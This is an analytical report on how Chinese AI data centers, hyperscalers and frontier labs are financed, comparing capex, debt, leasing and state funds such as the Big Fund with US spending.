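Rhodium surveyed 13 companies for its September report: the hyperscalers Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; the equipment maker Huawei; the three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom; the AI labs Zhipu and MiniMax; and four data center operators, GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei. The 2026 total is based mainly on what the hyperscalers and telecom companies have told investors they plan to spend. It is 103% higher than the 2025 total, which implies spending of about 459 billion yuan that year. Rhodium expects another 39% rise in 2027, to about $193 billion.

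The rating agency Moody's gives similar figures. It expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from $65 billion in 2025, and the six largest American hyperscalers to spend over $785 billion in 2026 (Caixin, 2026). Moody's estimates and the previous ones probably draw on the same company statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

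BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American data center investment in 2025 was about ten times China's. That estimate probably counted fewer Chinese companies than the September survey, so comparing it with the later ratio of six doesn't show that the gap narrowed. Ten times the survey's 2025 total is about $650 billion, more than the $529 billion that analysts at the end of 2025 expected the American hyperscalers to spend in 2026.

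Those American forecasts have since risen sharply. By early November analysts expected $871 billion for 2026 and $1.36 trillion for 2027, according to 财新's *AI融资热潮的兴起、裂痕与前景* (2026).

### The ByteDance problem

The 932 billion yuan almost certainly includes ByteDance's spending, because Rhodium names the company's increased spending plan as the largest contributor to this year's growth. However, ByteDance is missing from the list of 13 companies, and Rhodium describes the companies it surveyed as publicly traded, which ByteDance is not.

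Rhodium's assumption about ByteDance's spending matters because press reports differ widely. Early in 2026 the company was planning to spend 160 billion yuan. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that it raised its plan by at least 25% in May, which would bring it to about 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). Later reports mentioned $70 billion, or about 470 billion yuan, but sources disagree on whether the company has decided on that amount or is only considering it, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. ByteDance publishes no accounts that could show which figure is right.

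Rhodium probably used a figure well below $70 billion for ByteDance. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of the year, or 416 billion at an annual rate. Adding 470 billion for ByteDance would leave only 46 billion yuan of Rhodium's Chinese total for Huawei, the three telecom companies and everyone else. If Rhodium assumed 200 billion for ByteDance and the company actually spends 470 billion, the Chinese total rises to about 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion), and American spending is 4.5 times Chinese spending instead of six times.

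### Third-quarter results

Tencent and Alibaba have since reported their results for July to September, which 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026) compares.

| Billion yuan | Tencent | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, second quarter | 52.8 | 67.7 |
| Capex, third quarter | 81.4 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, third quarter | −69.1 | −34.5 |

Tencent's capex for the quarter was more than six times that of a year earlier. Its free cash flow was about -69 billion yuan, but would have been 16.9 billion yuan without advance payments for computing power. Those payments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan ($12.8 billion), more than its capex.

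The two companies together spent 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) on capex in the third quarter, 9% more than in the second. If they spend the same amount in the fourth quarter, they and Baidu will have spent at least 470 billion yuan over the year. Rhodium's forecast of 932 billion yuan also includes ByteDance and other companies. If ByteDance spends 200 billion, up to 262 billion of the forecast remains for the others, but if it spends 470 billion, these four companies alone will exceed the forecast. The forecast therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps low.

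The forecast for 2027 is less certain. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that the company might lower its long-term targets for computing power and investment because governments were changing their rules on access to computing power. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Wu still expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Baidu is more cautious. Its managers said they would invest where customer demand was clear and not chase foundation models blindly, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*.

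### Hardware spending and the labs' own money

The gap between the two countries depends heavily on what is measured:

| Measure | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center investment or AI capex, 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion | 6 |
| Money raised by the main independent labs, 2026 | about $355 billion | up to $41 billion | 9 or more |
| Data center capacity, end of 2025 | 52 gigawatts | 28 gigawatts | 2 |

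The American figure for the labs combines the first-quarter rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with Anthropic's share sales in May and November. It includes Amazon's conditional $35 billion and leaves out SpaceX's listing. The Chinese figure covers the four independent labs. Adding the first two rows would count the labs' server rent twice.

Companies can use the same servers to train models and to answer customers' questions, and they do not publish the split, so a ratio of six does not mean that American labs train with six times as much computing power. Tencent uses AI to choose advertisements. Its marketing revenue rose 22% to 43.6 billion yuan in the second quarter, and the company credits AI for some of the gain, according to Huxiu. Alibaba rents computing power to carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies.

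This also makes it hard to judge whether the spending pays off. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) points out that, on Rhodium's figures, the developers' model sales come to less than 8% of this year's AI capex. The share is so low partly because it leaves out advertising and most cloud revenue, and compares one year's sales with the cost of equipment that should last for several. Alibaba's cloud and computing business alone had revenue of 61 billion yuan in the third quarter, of which 17.9 billion came from AI products.

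More spending also does not always mean more computing power. Alibaba attributed part of its increase to higher prices for chip components. However, land and construction are cheaper in China, which helps explain why the gap in data center capacity, based on International Energy Agency figures, is much smaller than the gap in spending. But capacity is a poor measure of AI computing because it includes old facilities built for websites and office software, and because weaker chips do less computing per megawatt. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

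### Cash flow no longer covers the cost

Until recently, China's large technology companies could pay for their data centers with profits from shopping, games and advertising. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was minus 16 billion yuan ($2.4 billion), and in the third quarter the combined figure for Tencent and Alibaba was minus 104 billion yuan ($15 billion).

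The businesses that used to supply the cash are growing slowly. Consumer spending in China accounted for 57% of the hyperscalers' revenue in 2025. Alibaba's e-commerce profit fell 44% in the financial year to March 2026, mostly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. In the third quarter, Tencent's revenue grew 8% but its adjusted profit fell 6%, and Baidu's revenue fell 1%, as 东方财富网 reported.

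American companies have the same problem on a larger scale. The combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. Morgan Stanley estimates that capex now uses almost all of the American hyperscalers' operating cash flow, compared with an average of about 40% over the past decade. But their cloud businesses are far more profitable. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39% in the first half of 2026 and Google's had 34%, while Alibaba's had about 10% on a similar measure. Alibaba's margin had risen to 14.5% by the third quarter, though by then the company had merged its chip designer, T-Head, into the cloud division.

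Savings can cover the shortfall for a while. Baidu had 277 billion yuan ($41 billion) in cash and investments at the end of September. Moody's thinks the large companies in both countries could keep up this level of spending for 12 to 24 months without much damage to their credit. Alibaba doesn't expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028, around the end of that period. In August it also sold new shares worth HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) to pay for AI.

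### Why Chinese companies borrow from banks

The five American companies raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026, mostly in long-term bonds, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies mostly use bank loans, although they also sell some bonds. Tencent and Baidu sold 23.4 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) of yuan bonds in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025, a record for Chinese internet companies, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent, Baidu Sell Record Dim Sum Bonds for Cheap Funding* (2025).

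Cost does not explain the preference. Tencent and Baidu pay about 2.6% interest on their long-term yuan bonds, slightly less than the 2.8% Tencent typically paid on long-term yuan loans in 2025. The five American companies pay an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds.

Rhodium suggests two reasons why companies borrow from banks instead of issuing bonds, according to Huxiu. Banks require less public disclosure than bond investors do, and Chinese banks like data centers as collateral. 财新's *AI融资：从现金机器到资本机器* (2026) names restrictions on how companies may use the money, the currency of the bonds and their maturity as obstacles in the bond market itself. A company that wants to rent a data center in Malaysia, for example, needs dollars, but a domestic bond raises yuan. The same analysis estimates that Chinese AI companies will need 1.27 trillion to 3.5 trillion yuan of financing from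 2026 to 2030, but that domestic bonds will supply only about 7% of it. The bond market has enough buyers to absorb this easily.

ByteDance's $29.6 billion offshore loan is larger than the total the four independent labs raised in the first eight months of 2026. The company first asked for $20 billion, and lenders offered more than $30 billion. The loan runs for three years and can be extended for another two, with interest starting at 0.68 percentage points above the standard dollar rate, according to Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion*. In 2024, ByteDance paid 0.85 points above that rate.

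The loan is unsecured, so a preference for data centers as collateral can't explain it. "The banks practically are counting purely on ByteDance's name," a source told Reuters, according to PYMNTS's *ByteDance Lands $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Advances*. Disclosure and the lack of alternatives explain this loan better. A loan from a group of banks is one of the few ways an unlisted company can raise this much money quickly, as The Next Web (2026) observed when the talks began.

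Smaller AI companies get very little from banks. Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China have begun to offer "token loans", based on how much computing a company uses or sells. These loans are typically for several million yuan (under $1.5 million), according to Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026). A loan of that size would not cover a frontier lab's costs for a day.

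### Leasing

By Everlyn and colleagues' count, ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it. Its landlords pay for the buildings, so its capex understates the infrastructure it uses. Chinese hyperscalers also rent data centers abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect this overseas leased capacity to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that the Chinese companies rent from Western cloud companies.

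American companies lease on an even larger scale. The six largest have signed data center leases worth about $1.2 trillion, more than $820 billion of it for leases that have not yet begun. Capex comparisons that leave out leases therefore understate what both countries are committing to AI.

Chinese companies also use leasing to pay for chips. In a finance lease, a leasing company buys the equipment and the user pays for it over most of its useful life, much as with a loan. A government research institute found that 54.3% of new Chinese computing projects in the first half of 2026 involved finance leases. A company that already owns chips can sell them to a leasing company and rent them back, which frees cash to buy more chips. It can then do the same with the new ones.

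One company in Sichuan built up its stock of chips with this kind of borrowing and went bankrupt. Its bankruptcy caused losses at 15 licensed leasing companies in the second quarter of 2026. Lending against chips is riskier than lending against buildings, because newer chips can quickly reduce the value of older ones, and a lender who seizes a chip three years later may not recover much. Everlyn and colleagues also found high vacancy rates in Chinese data centers, although those suitable for AI fill quickly.

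### What Qwen, Seed and Hunyuan gain

Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed and Tencent's Hunyuan teams can train models on servers their parent companies also use for other work, and the parents' much larger profits can hide the teams' losses. Alibaba and ByteDance can also rent data centers abroad. Both have trained models partly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. In November, the US government moved to restrict this.

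Alibaba has given the clearest view of what such a lab costs. In the second quarter of 2026, it combined its model labs with its Qwen consumer and office products into one division and began to report the division's results separately. The division lost 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan. That loss was more than twice Zhipu's for all of 2025, but about a seventh of OpenAI's adjusted loss for the same quarter.

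The division's costs (its revenue plus its losses) were about 32 billion yuan ($4.8 billion) over the second and third quarters. At that rate, it would spend as much as DeepSeek raised in its June round in less than ten months. But these costs cover much more than research, including running the Qwen app for its users, which Alibaba named as one reason losses grew from a year earlier.

Much less is known about the other two, ByteDance and Tencent. ByteDance is training a model with ten trillion parameters, which suggests that its AI lab, Seed, has a very large budget. The Next Web claims that ByteDance could not pay for both this and its new data centers from operating cash flow alone, but ByteDance does not publish accounts, so the claim cannot be checked. Most of what Tencent earns from AI appears in its advertising revenue, so sales of its Hunyuan models would be a poor guide to how much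 it is willing to spend on them.

A wealthy technology company does not necessarily give its AI lab much money. Baidu has $41 billion in cash and investments, but it wants to build only the model features that its main businesses need. Investors fund an independent lab to build the best model it can, while an in-house lab has to compete with its parent company's cloud customers for chips.

### Which country's financing would better survive a downturn?

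The case for China is that its government can keep providing money when private investors stop. *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that in a long slump, Chinese state banks and funds could refinance weak projects and direct orders to domestic suppliers, while American investors would demand immediate cuts. It also describes another kind of circular deal, in which suppliers guarantee their own customers' projects. Nvidia, for example, has agreed to provide up to $105 billion of lease and power guarantees for an OpenAI data center in Ohio.

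American lenders are already charging weaker companies much more. Some unsecured bonds of the cloud company CoreWeave recently yielded almost 18%, and the price of insuring its debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years. Yet one of its projects had obtained an investment-grade loan of $8.5 billion. 财新's *影子银行2.0* (2026) explains that the large technology companies' commitments support this kind of borrowing without appearing as debt on their own balance sheets. If one of those companies got into trouble, lenders to many smaller ones could lose money at once. Demand for the large technology companies' own bonds has weakened too. Investors ordered almost $5 of bonds for every dollar on offer in February, but less than $2 in July.

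China has less of this debt, and AI is a smaller part of its economy. Even in 2027, the industry will account for only about 1.5% to 2% of total Chinese investment, so a collapse would do limited damage to the rest of the economy.

The case for the US is that its companies are richer and can borrow from more people. Moody's finds that they have higher share prices relative to their profits and a much deeper bond market, which make raising money cheaper. Chinese hyperscalers depend on household spending that is already weak. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects that in the long run a lack of finance will limit Chinese AI more than a lack of chips.

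Cytera's argument also fits the state telecom companies better than the biggest spenders, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are private. The American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan are coordinating ByteDance's record loan. The Chinese government could order state banks to replace foreign lenders, but Rhodium expects government support to go mainly to chips. State money might therefore keep data centers open and chip factories busy through a slump while the independent labs, which rely on the stock market, run out of cash.

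American companies have longer to repay their debt. Most of the bonds that American hyperscalers sold in 2025 run for more than five years, according to BIS researchers, so the companies would not soon have to repay or refinance much of that money if investors lost interest in AI. ByteDance will have to repay or extend its three-year loan around the end of 2029. A slump in 2027 or 2028 would also come while Alibaba was still spending more than it earned.

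## How much Chinese state money goes to chips, and how much to labs?

China's central government has raised about 687 billion yuan (almost $100 billion) in commitments for its semiconductor fund since 2014. Its AI fund has 60 billion yuan, and that fund's only publicly known stake in a frontier lab cost about 1 billion yuan. By this measure, the state has supported chips far more than labs. The gap is considerably smaller when you count the state money that also reaches labs through venture funds, state-owned companies and cheap computing.

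| Fund | Launched | Committed (billion yuan) | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment in particular |
| National AI Fund | January 2025 | 60 | Young companies throughout the AI supply chain |
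| National venture capital guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100 | Young companies in several priority industries |
| All guidance funds, central and local | Total at the end of 2024 | 7,700 | All priority industries |

The last row probably includes the Big Fund, so adding up the column would count some money twice.

### The Big Fund

The Big Fund buys shares in companies throughout the chip supply chain. According to Wang, most of its money came from the Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state bank that finances government priorities. The first phase backed the contract chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and suppliers of equipment and materials such as NAURA and Piotech. After ChatGPT appeared, the government launched the third phase to increase production of AI chips and the machines that make them.

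The third phase alone was worth $47.5 billion when it began, nearly as much as the $52.7 billion that the American CHIPS Act set aside for semiconductors. The CHIPS Act provides grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares that it can later sell. Chinese chip companies can receive subsidies and tax breaks on top of the fund's investment.

The Big Fund's third phase is much larger than any other recent state fund. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce, lists the largest investment funds that central state-owned companies joined in 2024 and 2025. The third phase is larger than the other eight funds on the list combined. The next largest, a fund for technology with both military and civilian uses, has 59.6 billion yuan.

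These figures are commitments, not money paid in, and they cover much more than AI, because SMIC and YMTC also supply makers of phones and other electronics. So 687 billion yuan is an upper limit on what the Big Fund has invested in AI chips.

By June 2026 the government was drafting an even larger plan, for a national network of AI data centers. It would cost about $295 billion (2 trillion yuan) over five years, and 80% of the technology would be Chinese, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). That is $59 billion a year, more than the whole third phase of the Big Fund. The 80% rule would guarantee Chinese chipmakers a large market, and labs might be able to rent the computing power. But a draft doesn't commit any money, and state-owned companies might pay for much of the network out of their own revenue.

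### The National AI Fund

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the National AI Fund in January 2025, days after the US tightened its export controls on chips. A state-backed firm in Shanghai manages it. Some of its 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) came from the third phase of the Big Fund, so the two funds' totals partly overlap.

The fund is meant to back young companies at every stage of the AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars, so labs have to compete with all of these for its money. At a press conference on 19 October 2026, an industry ministry official said the fund had invested in a number of good projects, but he didn't name any or give amounts, according to the Chinese site 战投观察.

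DeepSeek is the exception, because its shareholder register is public. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which has an indirect stake in DeepSeek, disclosed a price that valued the lab at 350.88 billion yuan in its first outside funding round. *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the filing, and its headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The National AI Fund reportedly paid 0.98 billion yuan, or 1.6% of the fund's capital, for its stake, which is consistent with that valuation.

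The Trump administration was also reportedly discussing government stakes in OpenAI and other labs in June 2026, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026).

### The venture capital guidance fund

China's main planning agency and the Ministry of Finance launched the 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) national venture capital guidance fund less than a year after the National AI Fund. It invests in three regional funds rather than choosing companies itself. The regional funds cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and they invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture firms.

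The three regional funds each have registered capital of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan. Together they must have more than the national fund, so some of their money comes from other investors. The government hopes the national fund will eventually draw a trillion yuan of regional and private money into its priority industries. Most of that would not be central government money.

The regional funds have signed more than 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, medicine, AI and other fields. Wang doesn't give the amounts or say whether any of the companies train large models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged investors to back young, small companies for the long term and to favour "hard technology", which usually means things like chips, robots and new materials. A software lab could be young and small but not count as hard technology.

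### Local guidance funds

The government began setting up venture funds in 2005, and between 2013 and 2018 an average of 238 new ones appeared each year. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the national AI plan of 2017 mostly redirected this system towards AI. Private venture firms clustered near the coast, but the government funds were more widely spread and could bring AI investment to inland provinces.

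By the end of 2024, China's 2,178 guidance funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). This total is the funds' registered capital, not money they have received or spent. It includes 155 funds for roads and other infrastructure built with private partners. The other funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, 62% of the 10.39 trillion they aimed to raise.

Only part of this money goes to AI. The estimate of $184 billion by 2023 is based on such a loose definition of an AI company that it is little help in judging how much labs received. The known local investments suggest that cities are at least as interested in robots as in AI models. Shenzhen set up a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). The humanoid robot maker Unitree raised nearly 1 billion yuan from a Shenzhen investment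 company, a central government internet fund and private investors. Funds from Beijing and Shanghai invested later.

Start-ups that combine AI with robots and other machines raised about 50 billion yuan from all kinds of investors in the first nine months of 2025, more than five times what private investors put into DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax in that whole year. Wang links the boom to the industry ministry's 2023 national guidelines on humanoid robots, after which provinces and cities set up their own robotics funds.

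Many local funds require a company to invest locally in return, for example by opening an office or factory. Fund managers have tended to prefer large, well-connected firms that were already close to a stock market listing. Under rules introduced in 2025, they are supposed to back younger companies, hold shares for longer and accept more losses. Since December 2025 the planning agency has scored funds on how well their investments match national priorities. These changes could bring labs more money, but only where local officials count model development as a priority.

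### Who has invested in each part of the industry?

Rhodium Group's report breaks down equity investment since 2023 by the type of investor. Huxiu summarises its findings:

| Part of the industry | State share of equity investment since 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 47% from guidance funds and state investment platforms, 14% from mostly state-owned banks |
| AI cloud computing | About 30% from direct government investment |
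| Models and applications | Mainly private money |

Government funds and banks supplied 61% of the equity invested in AI chip and server companies. Chinese banks normally lend rather than buy shares, but since March 2025 regulators have allowed more bank-owned investment companies to buy shares.

*China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from the think tank MERICS, similarly concludes that the state gives its heaviest support to semiconductors and leaves some software work to the large technology companies.

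The breakdown gives shares, not amounts, so it can't show how many more yuan went to chips. It may also understate the state's role in funding models, because private venture firms also invest state money. Government bodies and state-owned companies supplied 81% of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2025, up from 65% in 2019, according to Boullenois and colleagues. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) puts the 2025 share above 90%, using a different data provider.

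In DeepSeek's first outside round, counting 81% of the venture firms' 9 billion yuan as state money would raise the state's share from 1.9% to about 16%. That is close to the 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing business that government bodies own indirectly, but far below 61%. The 81% is a national average, though, and well-known firms such as IDG may rely less on state money than most.

### Indirect support for labs

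**Computing centers.** Governments and state-owned companies pay for data centers that labs can rent. The three state-owned telecom companies build them with their own capital budgets, and local governments have encouraged many more. Developers proposed over 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, but more than 100 of them have been cancelled. Many facilities have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. Spare capacity helps a lab only if the data center has suitable chips, so these centers are worth much less to labs than they cost to build.

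Cities also issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for rented chips. Vouchers support the company more directly, because it can use them for its own training.

**Electricity.** Industrial power costs 30% to 60% less in China than in developed countries, according to Bank of America research that Huxiu cites. Plentiful supply may be part of the reason, as China added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the US added about 51. Labs that rent computing power benefit only if their providers pass on the savings.

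The savings on electricity are small compared with the cost of AI chips. A data center that used 100 megawatts all year, paying 0.2 yuan less per kilowatt-hour than a foreign competitor, would save about 175 million yuan ($26 million) a year. That is less than a fifth of what the National AI Fund paid for its stake in DeepSeek.

**State customers.** Government bodies and state-owned companies issued hundreds of tenders for projects involving large models in the first half of 2024. The contracts were worth more than 1.3 billion yuan (about $180 million), over twice as much as in all of 2023. This was a lot of money for the young Chinese labs, given that Zhipu's revenue for all of 2024 was only about 312 million yuan.

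However, a lab has to spend part of this money on delivering the work. If labs had won every contract and earned the 48.8% margin that Zhipu made on its installations in 2025, they would have had about 630 million yuan left for research and other costs. But other kinds of companies probably won some of the contracts.

State demand has probably grown since then. In August 2025 the government began its "AI+" campaign to spread AI throughout the economy, and a manufacturing plan aims for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 applications. Government purchasing rules that took effect in January 2026 favour domestic products, including software. Chinese labs already had little foreign competition for government contracts, so the rules may help them less than the rise in demand does.

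China's central bank lends cheaply to commercial banks that agree to finance technology companies. It raised the program's limit from 200 billion yuan in 2022 to 1.2 trillion ($178 billion) in early 2026. Companies have to repay their loans, so the subsidy is only the interest they save. If the program lowers their interest rate by one percentage point, they save at most 12 billion yuan a year, shared among technology companies of every kind.

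Loans to small technology companies came to 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, 21% more than a year earlier, but little of this lending is likely to reach frontier labs.

**Grants and public research.** China plans to spend nearly 1.3 trillion yuan ($190 billion) of public money on science and technology in 2026, in fields from medicine to space. Some public money funds institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. This money supports model development, though none of it goes to private labs.

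Tencent was among the 25 listed companies that received the largest government grants in 2024. The 25 also included several airlines, an oil company and a pork producer, so Tencent's inclusion is not evidence of government support for AI.

### Comparing chips with labs

A fair comparison should start around 2023, because DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist before then. The Big Fund's third phase fits this period best, so all the ratios below use its 344 billion yuan as the figure for chips.

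The narrow definition counts only money that the National AI Fund is publicly known to have put directly into a frontier lab. By this definition, labs get 0.98 billion yuan and chips get about 350 times as much.

The broad definition adds state money that reaches labs through other investors. Four amounts are known or can be estimated:

- 0.98 billion yuan from the National AI Fund for DeepSeek.
- About 7.3 billion from the state through venture firms in DeepSeek's June round, assuming a state share of 81%.
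- About 7.7 billion from CITIC Securities, which is under state control, in DeepSeek's second round.
- About 5 billion for StepFun's January round, counted in full although private investors may have supplied part of it.

These come to 21 billion yuan, and the ratio falls to about 16.

| Definition of state money for labs | Chips (billion yuan) | Labs (billion yuan) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: known direct investment by the National AI Fund | 344 | 0.98 | about 350 |
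| Broad: adds venture firms, CITIC Securities and StepFun's round | 344 | 21 | about 16 |
| Upper limit: all of the National AI Fund and the venture guidance fund | 344 | 160 | about 2 |

The broad total for labs leaves out Moonshot and Zhipu, because the cost of the state's stakes in them is unknown. It also leaves out vouchers, public institutes and other indirect support.

The total for labs probably also misses some of DeepSeek's second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. The amounts they invested are not public. If state-linked investors supplied half of the round's 100 billion yuan, the total for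 labs would rise to about 63 billion and the ratio would fall to 5.

The chip total is incomplete too. Rhodium's breakdown shows that guidance funds and banks have invested heavily in chip and server companies, and not all of that money came from the Big Fund. Including the money from other sources would raise the ratio.

A larger problem is that the chip figure is money committed, while the narrow and broad figures for labs are mostly money already invested. If the third phase had invested only a tenth of its capital so far, the narrow ratio would still be 35, but the broad one would be less than 2. The Big Fund's first two phases have had at least seven years to invest, and their combined size of 343 billion yuan is almost the same as the third phase's. Using the first two phases instead gives the same ratios, although much of their money must have gone to chip companies before the current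 labs existed.

The last row of the table assumes that all the money in the two new central funds goes to model developers, although both funds also invest in other things, including chips. Even under that assumption, the Big Fund's third phase would be about twice as large.

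## Why has the Chinese state funded chips ahead of labs?

The central government has favoured chips mainly for two reasons. China buys its best AI chips from foreign companies, and foreign governments can stop the sales. Chinese companies, meanwhile, could build competitive models with private money. These reasons explain less about local governments, whose officials also need quick, visible results in their own cities. In 2026 state-owned companies began to invest heavily in DeepSeek, so the state's preference for chips may not last.

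### A supply that foreign governments can cut off

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It has no comparable way to stop Chinese labs from designing models, because much of the research is public and the labs can hire from China's own universities. A government worried about foreign pressure therefore gets more protection from funding a new chip factory than from funding another model.

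The timing of government spending supports this explanation. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed that Chinese models had fallen behind, yet the largest new fund afterwards was the Big Fund's third phase, for chips and chipmaking equipment. Singer and Sheehan explain that the American controls looked at the time like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI. Their early effect turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules, but nobody knew this in late 2022.

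The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports a similar explanation from CICC, a state-backed investment bank. In January 2026, CICC found that Chinese investment had concentrated on advanced semiconductors and other underlying technologies because the country was short of computing power. American investment had gone to data centers and the electricity to run them.

Officials also had little evidence that a lack of state money was holding the labs back. In 2017 Chinese AI start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI, compared with 38% for American ones. Private investment had collapsed by 2023, but DeepSeek could still draw on its founder's hedge fund, the large technology companies had their own profits, and the best Chinese models soon trailed the American ones by only months.

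If this explanation is right, we would expect the government to keep paying for Chinese chips even when foreign ones are available, because foreign supply could stop again. It seems to be doing so. Rhodium Group found that Chinese access to Nvidia's H200 chips appeared to be getting easier in 2026, the same year the government drafted its plan for data centers with 80% Chinese technology.

The explanation works less well for government grants, many of which come from local budgets. *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (Boullenois, Tian and Gormley, 2024) found that the median grant to listed semiconductor companies stagnated in the three years to 2023, when the American controls arrived. Much of the 2023 increase in grants went to airlines, mining companies and other struggling heavy industries.

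### Assets that banks can seize and officials can count

A Huxiu article gives one reason why government money helps to build computing hardware but rarely pays for frontier labs. A chip or server company owns buildings and machines that a bank can accept as collateral, and its production appears in the government's statistics, whereas a lab's value lies mostly in what a few hundred researchers know. The article summarises a report by Rhodium, and it is unclear whether the argument comes from that report or is Huxiu's own.

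DeepSeek is a good example of the problem. In the leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng said that the company's greatest interest, perhaps its only one, was keeping its team together. Because DeepSeek gives away its model weights, its shareholders would own little beyond computers and a well-known name if the researchers left.

Chinese officials tend to treat shares like loans, according to Boullenois and colleagues, so collateral can matter even to the Big Fund and the guidance funds, which buy shares rather than lend. The officials want a stable valuation and a guarantee that they will get the original sum back, because an investment loss can look like a loss of state property, or even like corruption.

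Banks have also become more important in the Big Fund itself. Local governments and companies from 12 cities and provinces contributed 64% of the money for its second phase, but the local share fell to 36% in the third. Large national banks made up the difference, and they are usually less willing to take long-term risks.

This explanation can also explain why local governments have paid for robot makers and ordinary data centers, which both have equipment that an official can inspect. Fear of foreign controls cannot explain this spending, because foreign governments have much less power to stop either one. The explanation also suggests that a lab should find state money easier to get once it owns physical assets. State investors supplied a much larger share of DeepSeek's second funding round than of its first, and by then DeepSeek was building a data center in Inner Mongolia. This fits the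 explanation, but DeepSeek was also preparing to list its shares, which gave investors another reason to buy.

### How state money reaches a company

National guidance funds rarely choose companies themselves. Their money often passes through regional funds and then smaller, privately managed funds before it reaches a company. The government uses this chain because private managers know the industries better and because it wants other investors to add money at each step.

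Wang explains that everyone along the funding chain has different aims. A national fund may officially last 15 to 20 years. Local officials change departments or regions every three to five years and want measurable progress before their next promotion review. Private managers run funds with short lives and often insist on the right to sell their shares back. By the time the money reaches a company, an investor that was supposed to wait 20 years may want results within three to five years.

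The common requirement to invest locally also favours factories over labs. Suppose a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund on the condition that the companies the fund backs spend 300 million yuan in the city. A robot maker can build an assembly plant, and the mayor can open it before moving to another post. A lab has no use for a plant, and its researchers may not want to leave Beijing or Hangzhou. The lab could rent computing power from a local data centre, but only if the centre has suitable chips.

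Local officials tie their new funds closely to the industries they already have. 姚 (2026), in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*, describes several funds from September 2026. The northeastern city of Shenyang set up a 1 billion yuan ($148 million) AI fund to build on its strengths in machinery, medicine and cars. Its main targets are robots and AI for manufacturing. A fund in Hunan province will invest in weighing and measuring instruments and support an industrial park for them in the city of Hengyang. Neither fund includes model development among its stated targets.

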